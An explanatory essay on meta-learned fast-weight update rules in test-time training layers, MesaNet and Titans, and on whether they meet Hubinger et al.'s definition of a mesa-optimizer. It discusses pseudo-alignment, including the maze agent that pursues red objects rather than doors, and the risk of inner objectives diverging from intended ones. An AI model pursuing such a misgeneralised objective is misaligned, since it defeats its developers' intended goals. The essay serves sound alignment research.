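# Meta-learned update rules in continual learners and whether they are mesa-optimizers

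## Learning inside a trained model, and what a mesa-optimizer is

A meta-learned update rule is a procedure, learned in an earlier phase of training, by which a neural network changes some of its own weights while it is in use. Weights are the numbers that determine what a network computes from its input. In most networks, including most large language models, the weights stop changing when training ends, so every user gets the same ones. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as largely static after release. They can use the text in their input, but they retain none of it once it is no longer there. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

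In some newer designs, part of the network keeps changing as it processes text, and training has shaped how it changes. Engineers are interested because this gives a model a fixed-size memory for very long texts. AI safety researchers are interested because such a network looks a lot like something they described and worried about in 2019, a trained model that itself runs an optimization, with an objective that may differ from the one its makers intended.

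### Slow weights and fast weights

The general idea is older than language models. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes a system of two networks, in which a slow net reads the input and generates changes to the weights of a fast net. The fast weights can change with every item of input, while the slow weights change only during training, over whole sequences, and then typically stay fixed. Von der Malsburg in 1981 and Hinton and Plaut in 1987 combined fast and slow weights, but they offered no way to learn how the fast weights should change (Hinton and Plaut ran the same training algorithm at two speeds). Schmidhuber provided one in the early 1990s by making the weight changes the output of a trainable network.

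In a language model the input arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From each token the slow weights compute three vectors: a key k, which is the address to write at, a value v, which is the content to store there, and a query q, which is the address to read from. The fast weights form a matrix W, and reading the memory means multiplying W by q. The simplest way of writing adds the product v kᵀ to W, so that k will afterwards retrieve v. Its weakness is that old content at the same address stays where it was and mixes with the new. A better rule, the delta rule, first looks up what W currently returns for k and then writes only the difference:

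W ← W + η (v − Wk) kᵀ

Here η is the write rate. Irie and Gershman pair this rule with the function ½‖v − Wk‖², half the squared distance between the stored content and the content that should be there. The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on that function. Gradient descent, which is also the standard way to train a neural network, computes how the error would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. So the method that trained the network runs again inside it, on a very small problem, each time a token comes in.

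### Two loops

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built a family of network layers on this principle, the test-time training layers, and gave the two levels the names that most later work uses. The inner loop changes W along the incoming text. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the larger network, and it sets the slow weights, written θ. As a pair of equations:

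inner loop: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

outer loop: find the θ that minimizes the average of L over the training texts, where L is the error in predicting the next token using W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on

The inner loss, ℓ, measures how badly the memory in these layers turns the key of token xₜ into its value. L is the outer loss. The slow weights θ appear in both lines because they produce the keys and values, and so determine what the inner loss measures. The outer loop adjusts θ by computing how a small change in θ would have altered every write to W and, through those writes, the predictions. In practice this requires taking gradients of gradients. The outer loop minimizes only L, and ℓ is not part of L, so a write that lowers ℓ without improving predictions does not reduce the outer loss.

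Designs differ in how much of the update rule the outer loop sets, so "meta-learned" is a matter of degree. In the layers of Sun and colleagues, the outer loop sets the projections that produce keys, values and queries, the starting point W₀, and a write rate η that varies with the token. Making η learnable lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, from 12.35 to 11.99 in a model of 125 million parameters. The researchers chose the squared error and the use of gradient descent by hand.

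Plain gradient adaptation is at the other end: an ordinary model takes training steps on the document it is processing, although nothing in its training prepared it for this. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) measures this as a baseline and separates it from two groups of designs. In one group, which includes test-time training layers and Titans, the update rule is part of pretraining. In the other, training adapts the whole model to the updates it will make in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) belongs to the second group. It also replaces the usual inner loss, which rewards reconstruction of the input, with one derived from next-token prediction. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a different method, in which the value that the model writes is its own internal state at the next position.

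Researchers can also change only the outer loop. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) keeps each model's existing update but changes the objective that trains it, so that training supervises the later use of what the memory stored. The inner and outer losses are therefore separate design choices, and one can't be inferred from the other.

### One weight, one number to learn

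The simplest case has a single fast weight W and the inner loss ½(Wk − v)². Let k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.5, and let W start at 0. The gradient is (Wk − v)k, which is −2 at the start, so the first update adds 0.5 × 2 to W and brings it to 1. The gradient is then −1, so the second update brings W to 1.5, and a third would bring it to 1.75. Each step halves the remaining error, so W approaches 2 but never reaches it.

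An outer loop can now choose η, with the error after one update as its outer loss. One update from zero gives W = 2η, so the remaining loss is ½(2η − 2)², or 2(1 − η)². This loss is 0.5 at η = 0.5 and falls to zero at η = 1, where W reaches 2 in a single step. The outer loop finds this write rate only by scoring the result of the update.

The answer depends on the stream, however. Suppose that v jumps at random between 1 and 3, and that the outer loss is the squared error of W as a forecast of the next v. With η = 1, the weight copies the last value, so it is wrong by 2 half of the time, and the average squared error is 2. With η = 0.5, the average over a long stream is about 1.33, and it falls towards 1 as η shrinks and W settles near the mean. On a short stream, a very small η does badly because W hardly leaves zero. The inner loss is the same function in both cases, but the outer loop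 arrives at different rules, one that overwrites and one that averages.

Learning during use helps only when streams differ in ways that could not be learned in training. If v were 2 in every stream the system encountered, an outer loop that could set the starting point would set W₀ = 2, and the inner loop would have nothing left to learn.

### How long the change lasts

Fast weights are one of several ways in which a model can adapt after training, and the terms for these methods overlap. It is most useful to order the methods by how long the learned change lasts. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning during use from mere computation during use by whether the change persists. For example, a model that samples many answers to a question and keeps the best may do better on that question, but the model is unchanged for the next one.

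In-context learning is the shortest-lived kind. A model follows the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt, with all its weights fixed. The effect lasts while the examples remain in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. The effect of test-time training, in its usual form, lasts hardly longer. In the layers of Sun and colleagues, every new sequence starts from the same W₀, so any changes to W from one document are discarded at the start of the next.

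Looking back over context and rewriting weights are less distinct than the words suggest. The attention mechanism of a standard language model keeps a growing list of all past keys and values, K and V, and compares each query q with the whole list. Without the softmax, the step that sharpens those comparisons, the output is V(Kᵀq). This equals (VKᵀ)q, and VKᵀ is exactly the matrix W that the simplest fast-weight rule builds up by addition. As Irie and Gershman point out, the same computation can therefore be described in either way. Knowing that a design changes "weights" thus tells us little about it. I think any comparison should also cover how long the change lasts and what it can affect, neither of which is specified by a label such as "test-time training".

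Changes that outlast the sequence are further along the scale. A system can write notes to an external store and retrieve them in a later session, or it can change its parameters and keep the change. Hou and colleagues rank the context window as the quickest to write to and the most volatile, parameters as taking the most resources to change but giving the most stable recall, and external memory as in between. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares context and weight updates in agents after deployment, and its findings support studying the two together.

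A continual learner, at the long end of this scale, is a system that keeps what it learns beyond one context and continues learning after release. Behrouz and colleagues describe the scale as a range of update frequencies. They say a standard language model has only the two extremes, attention that adapts at every token and feedforward layers that never change in use. Their own design, Hope, adds levels in between. Most of the working systems described above belong near the short end, and Feng and colleagues fairly call theirs a step towards continual learning. The difference matters considerably for safety, because a bad change that stays and accumulates is a bigger problem than one that disappears with the document.

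### Optimizers that training produces

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because the definition depends on what happens inside the system, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its human designer did any searching.

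Training a network involves at least one optimizer, the learning algorithm that searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base optimizer and its selection criterion the base objective. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they translate as "below") and the criterion used in its internal search the mesa-objective. The term describes the kind of algorithm the network runs and does not imply a second agent hidden inside it. They use evolution as an example. It selected organisms for reproductive fitness and produced human brains, but people plan and choose by their own standards and sometimes decide not to have children.

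Their account of the relation between the levels has the same shape as the two loops:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The base optimizer selects the parameters θ according to how well the resulting policy π_θ, the system's way of acting, scores on the base objective. The policy comes from maximizing the mesa-objective, O_mesa. Like ℓ in the outer loss, O_mesa does not appear in the base optimizer's score. The comparison is imperfect because the formula assumes that the inner search finds the best policy, whereas a test-time training layer takes a small step on a memory matrix. Also, in the 2019 account, programmers do not specify a mesa-objective directly; it is found through training.

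Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might find an optimizer rather than a set of fixed responses. The environment has N variants, each of which needs a different policy. The base optimizer has a fixed amount P of optimization, and building a system that can do an amount x of optimization itself uses up f(x) of it. The rest is divided among the variants, so each one receives (P − f(x))/N + x in total. If each further unit of x uses up more of P than the last, the best x is the point where f′(x) = N. More variety therefore favours more optimization at run time. The single-weight example above works the same way, since the answer can be stored in W₀ when there is one stream but is better learned on arrival when there are many. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model's simplifications are questionable, but text is varied, which is some reason to expect training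 on it to favour learning at run time.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective. The mesa-objective is the criterion an optimizer uses internally, so only optimizers have one. The behavioral objective is what a system appears to be optimizing, judging from its behavior. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from actions, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, in the trivial sense that it always behaves like a bottle cap.

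The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective without any sign of it in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and training cannot distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue door, as intended, or it may competently navigate to the red objects. An optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and robustly aligned if the two agree across different conditions. The agent is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence that training produces pseudo-aligned systems, but it shows that high training scores cannot rule them out.

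In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. They noted that an ability to store information would favour it, and they called a network that keeps its state from one episode to the next "currently completely hypothetical". Researchers are now working towards such networks, and they have deliberately built a gradient step into fast-weight models. Irie and Gershman note that people often call this kind of inner optimization "mesa-optimization".

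The first question is whether these designs meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer, given that each update is a single step and that engineers specified the form of the inner loss. The second, which doesn't depend on the first, is whether a learned update rule can aim at something other than what the outer loop trained it for. This is the same question as in the maze example, applied to a memory instead of an agent.

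## The case that these designs are literally mesa-optimizers

The case starts from the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. A test-time training layer searches over settings of its fast weights W, which determine how it turns later queries into outputs. Its objective is the inner loss, which is written in the code and so doesn't have to be inferred from the system's behavior. In the delta rule, for example, the layer computes the error v − Wk as an intermediate result that a programmer could print out.

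Hubinger and colleagues treat ordinary training as a search through possible weights, even though each gradient step works out a direction and moves without comparing candidates. The inner loop works the same way, so anyone who excludes it for not comparing candidates would have to exclude the base optimizer as well. Taking just one step per token makes little difference, since ordinary training takes one step per batch of data, and a long document gives the inner loop thousands of steps.

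Some writers would loosen the definition instead. Demski's *Selection vs Control* proposes splitting the idea of an optimizer into selection, which searches through options, and control, which steers towards a target as it goes, roughly as a thermostat does. It points out that the 2019 definition admits only selection. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* goes further and argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require explicit search. A layer that corrects W a little after each error resembles a thermostat, so it would qualify more easily under a wider definition. But the literal case doesn't need a wider definition and is more convincing without one.

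The harder condition to meet is the "mesa" one, which requires that training produce the optimizer. In a test-time training layer, engineers wrote the gradient step themselves, so it matters whether training ever produces such an optimizer on its own.

### An optimizer that nobody wrote

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for one in Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. The weights of these models stay fixed in use, so any fast weights would have to be implicit, held in the activations (the intermediate values that a network computes from its input).

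The training data were synthetic sequences of vectors. In the basic task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix A, plus some noise. Every sequence had its own randomly drawn A, so to predict well, a model had to estimate A from the earlier vectors in the sequence. In one harder version, the model received only 5 numbers of a 15-number state, and in another, a small neural network made the dynamics nonlinear. The outer loss was the squared error in predicting the next vector.

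The hypothesis was that a trained model fits a matrix W to the transitions so far, by gradient descent on the sum of ½‖sᵢ₊₁ − Wsᵢ‖², and then predicts Wsₜ. One gradient step from W = 0 gives W = η Σ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ, so the prediction is η Σ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢᵀsₜ). Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes this sum if sᵢ is the key, sᵢ₊₁ the value and sₜ the query. Von Oswald and colleagues proved a more general version that allows any starting W. They also showed that a stack of such layers can first rescale the inputs so that one final step gets close to the least-squares solution.

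A network that can run this algorithm won't necessarily learn it in training, so the researchers examined trained models. In models with a single layer of linear attention, the weight matrices had the predicted block pattern. The researchers read a few numbers off those matrices and built an artificial layer from those numbers alone. Averaging its weights with the trained ones hardly changed the test loss. In six-layer linear models, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 trained parameters.

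For deeper networks, the evidence came more from probes, which are simple linear models trained to read a quantity off the activations. Probes for the next vector and for the rescaled inputs became more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts, as we would expect if successive layers carried out successive steps of an optimization. Probes alone are fairly weak evidence, because a network may contain a quantity that it never uses.

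Replacing parts of the network is a better test. In full Transformers with softmax, von Oswald and colleagues swapped one attention layer at a time for a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, the swap reduced performance only slightly for every layer except the first, which copies each vector next to its predecessor to form the pairs that later layers fit. As context grew, the prediction error of a seven-layer Transformer also fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to resemble the Transformer.

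A control experiment in which all sequences shared the same A seems especially relevant to the definition. The signs of an inner optimizer largely disappeared. A one-layer model did far better than a gradient step could, its weights were harder to interpret, and the probes barely improved with depth. Apparently the model had stored A in its slow weights. So whether a learner appeared inside the network depended on how varied the data were, which fits the 2019 toy model, where variety favors optimization at run time.

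The other result came from giving the trained models a task they had never seen, a list of regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Their predictions improved as the list grew, but not as much as they could have, because the models had learned to pair every vector with its successor and so also fitted the meaningless pairs (y₁, x₂), (y₂, x₃) and so on. Ordinary least squares on the same mixture of real and spurious pairs produced a similar error curve, including an early rise in error before it falls. The models apparently went on fitting successors even though this was wrong for the new task. One would expect this if they had a real mesa-objective, rather than one that merely describes their good performance. The mismatch between the objective and the task is mild here, and training a single separator token to put between the examples reduced it considerably.

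### From toy sequences to language models

Writers on AI safety forums have extensively debated a general reason to expect inner learners. Training can change the slow weights only after the model has answered and been scored. If a good answer depends on something that differs between sequences, training comes too late to supply it, so the model has to infer it while processing the sequence. Text seems to meet this condition, because a reader has to infer the writer's aim from the prompt.

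I think the argument is sound, but it shows only that the model must respond to its context and leaves open whether it does so by optimizing. A chess program has to process the board position before each move, and few people would call that learning. Similarly, a language model might recognize a prompt as a translation exercise, a task it learned well in training, and translate using the context without learning anything from it.

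In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) support this doubt with experiments. They separate two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a Transformer perform gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The second, stronger claim is that the weights produced by pretraining on natural text do this for any well-defined task. They argue that the published evidence supports only the first claim. Much of it came from models trained directly on regression problems. One example is *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), an earlier paper from von Oswald's group, which concluded that trained Transformers "become mesa-optimizers". *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), which is sympathetic to the idea, also says that the empirical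 evidence comes from training on random instances of linear regression.

Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters. For a model of this size, the theoretical construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of entries equal to zero, but LLaMA-7B's matrices are far less sparse. The model's answers also changed when the researchers reordered eight examples in the prompt, whereas gradient descent on the average error over a set of examples gives the same result in any order. The answers changed more than the results of stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common variants that do depend on order.

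Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the examples they had otherwise put in the prompt, and compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. The fine-tuned model's predictions agreed less with the prompted model's than the prompted model's predictions agreed with each other when the examples were reordered. The fine-tuned model also learned much less well than the prompted one. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512. Their explanation is that a prompted model may recognize the task and draw on what it already knows.

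These results are a problem for the ambitious claim, but less of one for mesa-optimization as such. The comparison is with fine-tuning, which changes the model's actual weights, either all of them or the value matrix of a single layer, whereas the optimizer that von Oswald and colleagues describe fits a small implicit model to features from earlier layers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search through all the possible sub-models. Sensitivity to order isn't decisive either, since some kinds of gradient descent are quite sensitive to it. In the one-weight example with η = 0.5 and W starting at 0, the delta rule ends at 1.75 if the values arrive as 1 then 3, and at 1.25 if they arrive as 3 then 1.

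The *Uncovering* experiments address one of the complaints, because those models were trained only to predict the next item, not to do regression from examples. But they still used streams of vectors, and von Oswald and colleagues say the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also proposes only that Transformers "may" learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, a version of the method that works with similarities between examples. It is therefore an open question whether in-context learning in pretrained language models is gradient descent on some identifiable loss.

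Fast-weight designs avoid this dispute, because nobody has to reverse-engineer their optimizer. The clearest example came out of the same 2023 project.

### The mesa-layer

If a Transformer needs many layers to approximate a least-squares fit, a layer that solves the problem outright should do the job better. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer, the mesa-layer, partly as a test of their hypothesis. At each token t it uses the fast weights that minimize

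J(W) = ½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + ½ λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over all tokens i up to t. The first term is the delta rule's loss, applied to the whole history and not just to the latest token. The second term penalizes large weights, which keeps the layer from fitting noise, and the outer loop sets its strength λ > 0.

To find the minimum, take the gradient with respect to W and set it to zero:

−Σ (vᵢ − Wkᵢ)kᵢᵀ + λW = 0

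Collecting the terms that contain W gives W(Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI) = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Now write Gₜ for Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and Hₜ for Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ. The solution is

Wₜ = Gₜ(Hₜ + λI)⁻¹

The inverse always exists because xᵀ(Hₜ + λI)x = Σ (kᵢᵀx)² + λ‖x‖² is positive for any nonzero vector x. This also means that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so this W is its only minimum.

Gₜ is the memory that the simplest fast-weight rule builds by addition. Hₜ records how much the keys overlap, and multiplying by the inverse removes most of the interference between contents stored at similar addresses. The layer doesn't have to keep the old tokens to do this. If Rₜ stands for (Hₜ + λI)⁻¹, a standard formula updates Rₜ from Rₜ₋₁ and the newest key, and the solution becomes

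Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)(Rₜkₜ)ᵀ

This is the delta rule with the write rate η replaced by the matrix Rₜ. Rₜ shrinks along directions that past keys have already covered, so the layer writes less strongly to familiar addresses than to new ones.

With one weight and k = 1, the formula reduces to Wₜ = (v₁ + … + vₜ)/(t + λ). If λ is tiny, W is the running average. On the earlier stream that jumps between 1 and 3, its expected squared error in predicting the next value is 1 + 1/t, or 1.1 after ten tokens. The delta rule with η = 0.5 has an expected squared error of about 1.33. Least squares automatically lowers its write rate as evidence accumulates, whereas the outer loop must set the delta rule's rate in advance.

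Von Oswald and colleagues found that a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed every other model they tried, including seven-layer Transformers, on all three kinds of synthetic sequence. This supports their interpretation of what the Transformers were approximating. But the mesa-layer weighted old tokens as heavily as new ones, and it had to process tokens one at a time, which makes training slow on modern chips.

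### MesaNet

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, removed both limitations and put the layer into language models of 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters. They report that the original version was about ten times slower to train at roughly 400 million parameters, and that its perplexity was 3.2 points worse because it could not learn to forget. In the new version, gates computed from each token control how much to carry over and how strongly to write:

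Gₜ = (1 − αₜ)Gₜ₋₁ + ηₜvₜkₜᵀ

Hₜ = (1 − αₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + ηₜkₜkₜᵀ

The layer then solves (Hₜ + Λ)x = qₜ for x and outputs Gₜx. The diagonal matrix Λ replaces λI and allows a separate penalty for each direction. Solving for x gives the same output as finding the best W and multiplying it by qₜ, but it needs no explicit inverse. The layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a rough answer and improves it step by step. With no steps, x is qₜ, and the layer becomes a plain additive memory with gates. The number of steps therefore controls how much inner optimization the layer does, from none to almost complete.

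The main comparison used models of 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. The models differed only in the layer that mixes information between tokens, and each had its own tuned learning rate. Average perplexity over six text collections was 14.05 for DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, 13.87 for gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting, and 13.79 for MesaNet. MesaNet roughly matched an ordinary Transformer in perplexity, but the Transformer was well ahead on tasks that require a model to recall something from its context, scoring 52.3% against 41.8% for MesaNet and 39.5% for gated DeltaNet. MesaNet was best at unscrambling words after 100 examples, scoring 10.1% against 8.9% for gated DeltaNet and 7.0% for the Transformer.

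Replacing a single gradient step with a near-exact solution helps, but only slightly on ordinary text. A crude optimizer already provides most of the benefit. The extra computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of solver steps, although text generation speed stayed competitive in tests.

Reducing the number of solver steps after training tests whether the model relies on the optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with 30 steps, and its predictions got worse when they then used fewer, particularly late in a sequence. When they let the solver stop as soon as its remaining error was small enough, an average of about nine steps did as well as 30. This is reasonably good evidence that a language model can depend on how well its inner problem is solved, but it isn't conclusive, because almost any change from training conditions can hurt a network. The inner problems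 also differed a lot within one model. In every layer, one or two attention heads had problems that became harder to solve as the text went on, and these were often heads with almost no forgetting.

The MesaNet paper itself draws the connection to Hubinger and colleagues, but notes that training discovers the inner objectives and not the optimizers. Engineers chose the squared error and the solver, while the outer loop learned the keys, values, gates and penalties, which together determine what the layer fits and how much each past token counts. MesaNet therefore only partly meets the standard in the same group's 2023 paper, which reserved "mesa-optimizer" for a process that a model acquires through training rather than one inherent in its design. A defender of the literal case can reply that Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 concern was where the objective comes from, so if training determines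 the objective, it matters much less that a person wrote the solver.

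## The case that these designs are engineered memory

The opposing case also starts from the 2019 text. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a learned optimizer can arise, and they call only one of them mesa-optimization. It happens when training selects a model for doing some other job well, and that model optimizes because optimizing helps with the job. The other is meta-optimization, in which optimizing is itself the task. Their example is a meta-learning system that helps to tune a gradient descent process.

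The two cases also differ in where the objective comes from. A mesa-optimizer's objective is "not specified directly by the programmers", which is why it may not match the base objective. A test-time training layer's objective does seem to be specified directly, since engineers wrote its loss and its gradient step, and the outer loop then tuned that existing procedure. This is close to the example of tuning gradient descent.

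On a closer reading, the passage fits these layers less neatly. In meta-optimization the task is itself optimization, whereas the outer loop of a test-time training layer minimizes next-token error, not the inner loss ℓ. The layer is a third case, an optimizer that people built into a model and then trained for something else. Hubinger and colleagues mention this case in a footnote, citing TreeQN, an agent that searches a tree of possible futures and is an optimizer "by design", and Universal Planning Networks, which have gradient descent built in. They use both to illustrate what training might one day find by itself.

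Later they discuss hard-coded optimization, in which people write the optimizer and the trained part of the system supplies only the objective. This describes a fast-weight layer fairly well, since the slow weights supply the keys and values. Hubinger and colleagues suggest hard-coding as a safeguard, because a model that already has a strong optimizer gains less from developing another, which supports the memory view. But in their discussion of alignment, they say hard-coding might let people specify or train "the mesa-objective" directly, and they still call the system a mesa-optimizer. So they don't reserve the term for optimizers that nobody wrote. They also warn that even with a hard-coded optimizer, training data would underdetermine a learned objective in unfamiliar conditions.

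Their related-work section is similarly mixed. They treat much of meta-learning as meta-optimization, but add that researchers can also do meta-learning through mesa-optimization. Their examples are two reinforcement learning projects, from Wang's and Duan's groups, in which a trained network appeared to run its own learning procedure in each new environment without retraining. Hubinger and colleagues thought this work came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The Transformers that von Oswald's group trained on synthetic sequences belong with these networks because no one wrote an inner update for them, but DeltaNet does not, because its designers wrote its update rule.

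On a strict reading of the 2019 text, "hard-coded optimization" is probably the best name for what a test-time training layer does. That label is only partly reassuring, because a designer can write the form of a loss and leave its content to training, as in MesaNet. Hubinger later used looser wording on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he described a mesa-optimizer as a model that is itself doing optimization, with no condition about who wrote the optimizer.

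### Storing a vector and changing the world

If we grant that the layer optimizes, it optimizes how accurately a matrix returns one vector when multiplied by another, and the people who build these systems describe them in those terms. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Titans as an architecture with a long-term memory, a small neural network that updates itself as text arrives. MIRAS is a framework for designing such memories, in which an engineer chooses the structure that holds the memory, the inner loss, the way of retaining old content, and the algorithm that makes the updates. One variant, YAAD, replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which statisticians use for data with outliers because it penalizes large errors less severely. A single typo in a long document therefore has less effect on the memory.

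A planner does something quite different. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, studies a network it calls a "model organism" of a mesa-optimizer. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal state, and search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion.

Suppose a document gives Tuesday as the day of a meeting. A memory layer computes a key k for the meeting's day and a value v for Tuesday, then changes W so that Wk moves closer to v. The inner step treats k and v as fixed, so it can lower the loss only by changing W. Once Wk = v, the loss is zero and can't be reduced further. A planner whose objective was to have the meeting take place on Tuesday would compare actions, such as writing to the organizer or editing the calendar, and predict the result of each. More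 computing power might let the planner find a more effective or more drastic plan, but it would only make the memory layer recall "Tuesday" more exactly. MesaNet offers some evidence for this, since it solves its inner problem almost completely and this lowered perplexity only slightly.

This difference matters because Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. In a footnote, they say their ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that internal search is enough to expect a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A regression step looks like a case where search isn't sufficient.

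The 2019 vocabulary also fits poorly here because Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as the criterion for choosing between possible outputs, whereas the inner loss is a criterion for choosing between settings of W. The layer then outputs Wq without comparing it with anything. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* argues more generally that the base objective selects systems while the mesa-objective selects actions, so it is unclear what it would mean for the two to agree. This objection also applies to memory layers, where L compares values of θ and ℓ compares values of W. It doesn't rule out relating the two objectives, though, because we can still ask whether lowering ℓ also lowers L on a given text.

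The more important reply is that a memory objective can still shape action. A comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* discusses bandit algorithms, which learn by trial which of several levers pays best. The commenter thinks that a bandit's updates to its value estimates are probably benign, and wouldn't normally call them search. A standard update for a lever with estimated payoff Q, after it pays r, is

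Q ← Q + η (r − Q)

This is the delta rule with one weight, k = 1 and v = r. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 3, with both estimates starting at 2 and η = 0.5. After one pull of each, the estimates are 1.5 and 2.5. If the algorithm then pulls whichever lever has the higher estimate, it will choose the better one from then on. Each update only made an estimate more accurate, and the inner loss, ½(r − Q)², does not favor high rewards. The system still seeks them because another part of it uses the estimates to choose levers.

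A language model's fast weights also affect its outputs. If the keys came to encode situations and the values actions that had worked in them, a more accurate memory would be a better policy. Something outside the memory would have to judge which actions had worked, and the slow weights could do that. So the argument from storage is convincing for a single layer but much weaker for a model that contains such a layer.

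### Learning that ends with the context

Behrouz and colleagues, who designed some of these systems, give a further reason to call them memory. In their paper on nested learning, they classify test-time training and test-time memorization as "parametric in-context learning". The model compresses its context into parameters, whereas ordinary attention keeps the tokens, but either way it loses what it learned once the context is gone. On this view, a test-time training layer is a different way of reading a prompt. Because W is reset for each document, testers can examine its starting point before release.

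This is a good reason to worry less about current designs, but it doesn't affect whether they are optimizers. The 2019 definition has no requirement for how long anything lasts, and a chess program that erases its search tree after every game has still searched. Hubinger and colleagues expected stored state to favour mesa-optimization, but they didn't make it a condition.

A context can also be very long. Behrouz and his co-authors report that Titans scales to more than 2 million tokens, which is longer than a dozen novels. Their post describes surprising input as a candidate for "permanent storage" in the long-term memory. That is hard to reconcile with the nested-learning account unless "permanent" means for the rest of the context. If an assistant processed months of correspondence as one sequence, a bad update near the beginning could influence everything after it.

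Persistence is also a design choice, and the nested-learning paper presents it as one. A designer can decide, for each level of update speed, whether learning stops or continues and whether any of it passes to slower levels. Behrouz and colleagues attribute the familiar division between training and use to the lack of transfer from fast levels to slow ones. They also describe pretraining as in-context learning with the entire training set as its context, so calling something "in-context learning" doesn't imply that it is temporary or minor. An engineer could make the fast weights of a test-time training layer outlast a document by not resetting them, although the layer might then perform badly because its training always began from W₀. Hope already includes memory blocks meant to last longer.

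### Where other definitions draw the line

A critic of the literal view can also argue that it proves too much. Behrouz and colleagues show that ordinary softmax attention solves a regression problem. For a query q, its output is the vector m that minimizes

Σ s(kᵢ, q) ‖vᵢ − m‖²

where s(kᵢ, q) measures how well each key matches the query. Setting the gradient to zero gives m = Σ s(kᵢ, q)vᵢ / Σ s(kᵢ, q), the weighted average that attention computes. They treat the simplest fast-weight rule in the same way. Adding ηvkᵀ to W is a gradient step on −vᵀWk, a function that has no minimum, because a larger W can always lower it further. If these count as inner optimizers, every standard Transformer contains many of them, and the word "mesa-optimizer" no longer distinguishes Titans or MesaNet from anything else.

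In the forum thread *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, nostalgebraist raised a similar problem, arguing that calling a program an optimizer is vacuous unless it could adapt to a different objective, because for any program one can invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does. Another commenter responded to the general doubt by citing the 2019 definition, which gradient descent on a squared error satisfies, and argued against reserving the word "optimizer" for power-seeking agents.

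Fast-weight designs pass nostalgebraist's test in one sense. In MIRAS, an engineer can replace the squared error with the Huber loss and keep the same update algorithm, so the loss is a real component and not a description added afterwards. But the trained model can't take on a new objective this way while it is in use.

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that humans, who are supposed to be the standard example, clearly don't meet the definition because most of the optimization we do is implicit. A definition that includes a least-squares solver but excludes people doesn't capture the concern that motivated it, and several writers have tried to replace or refine it.

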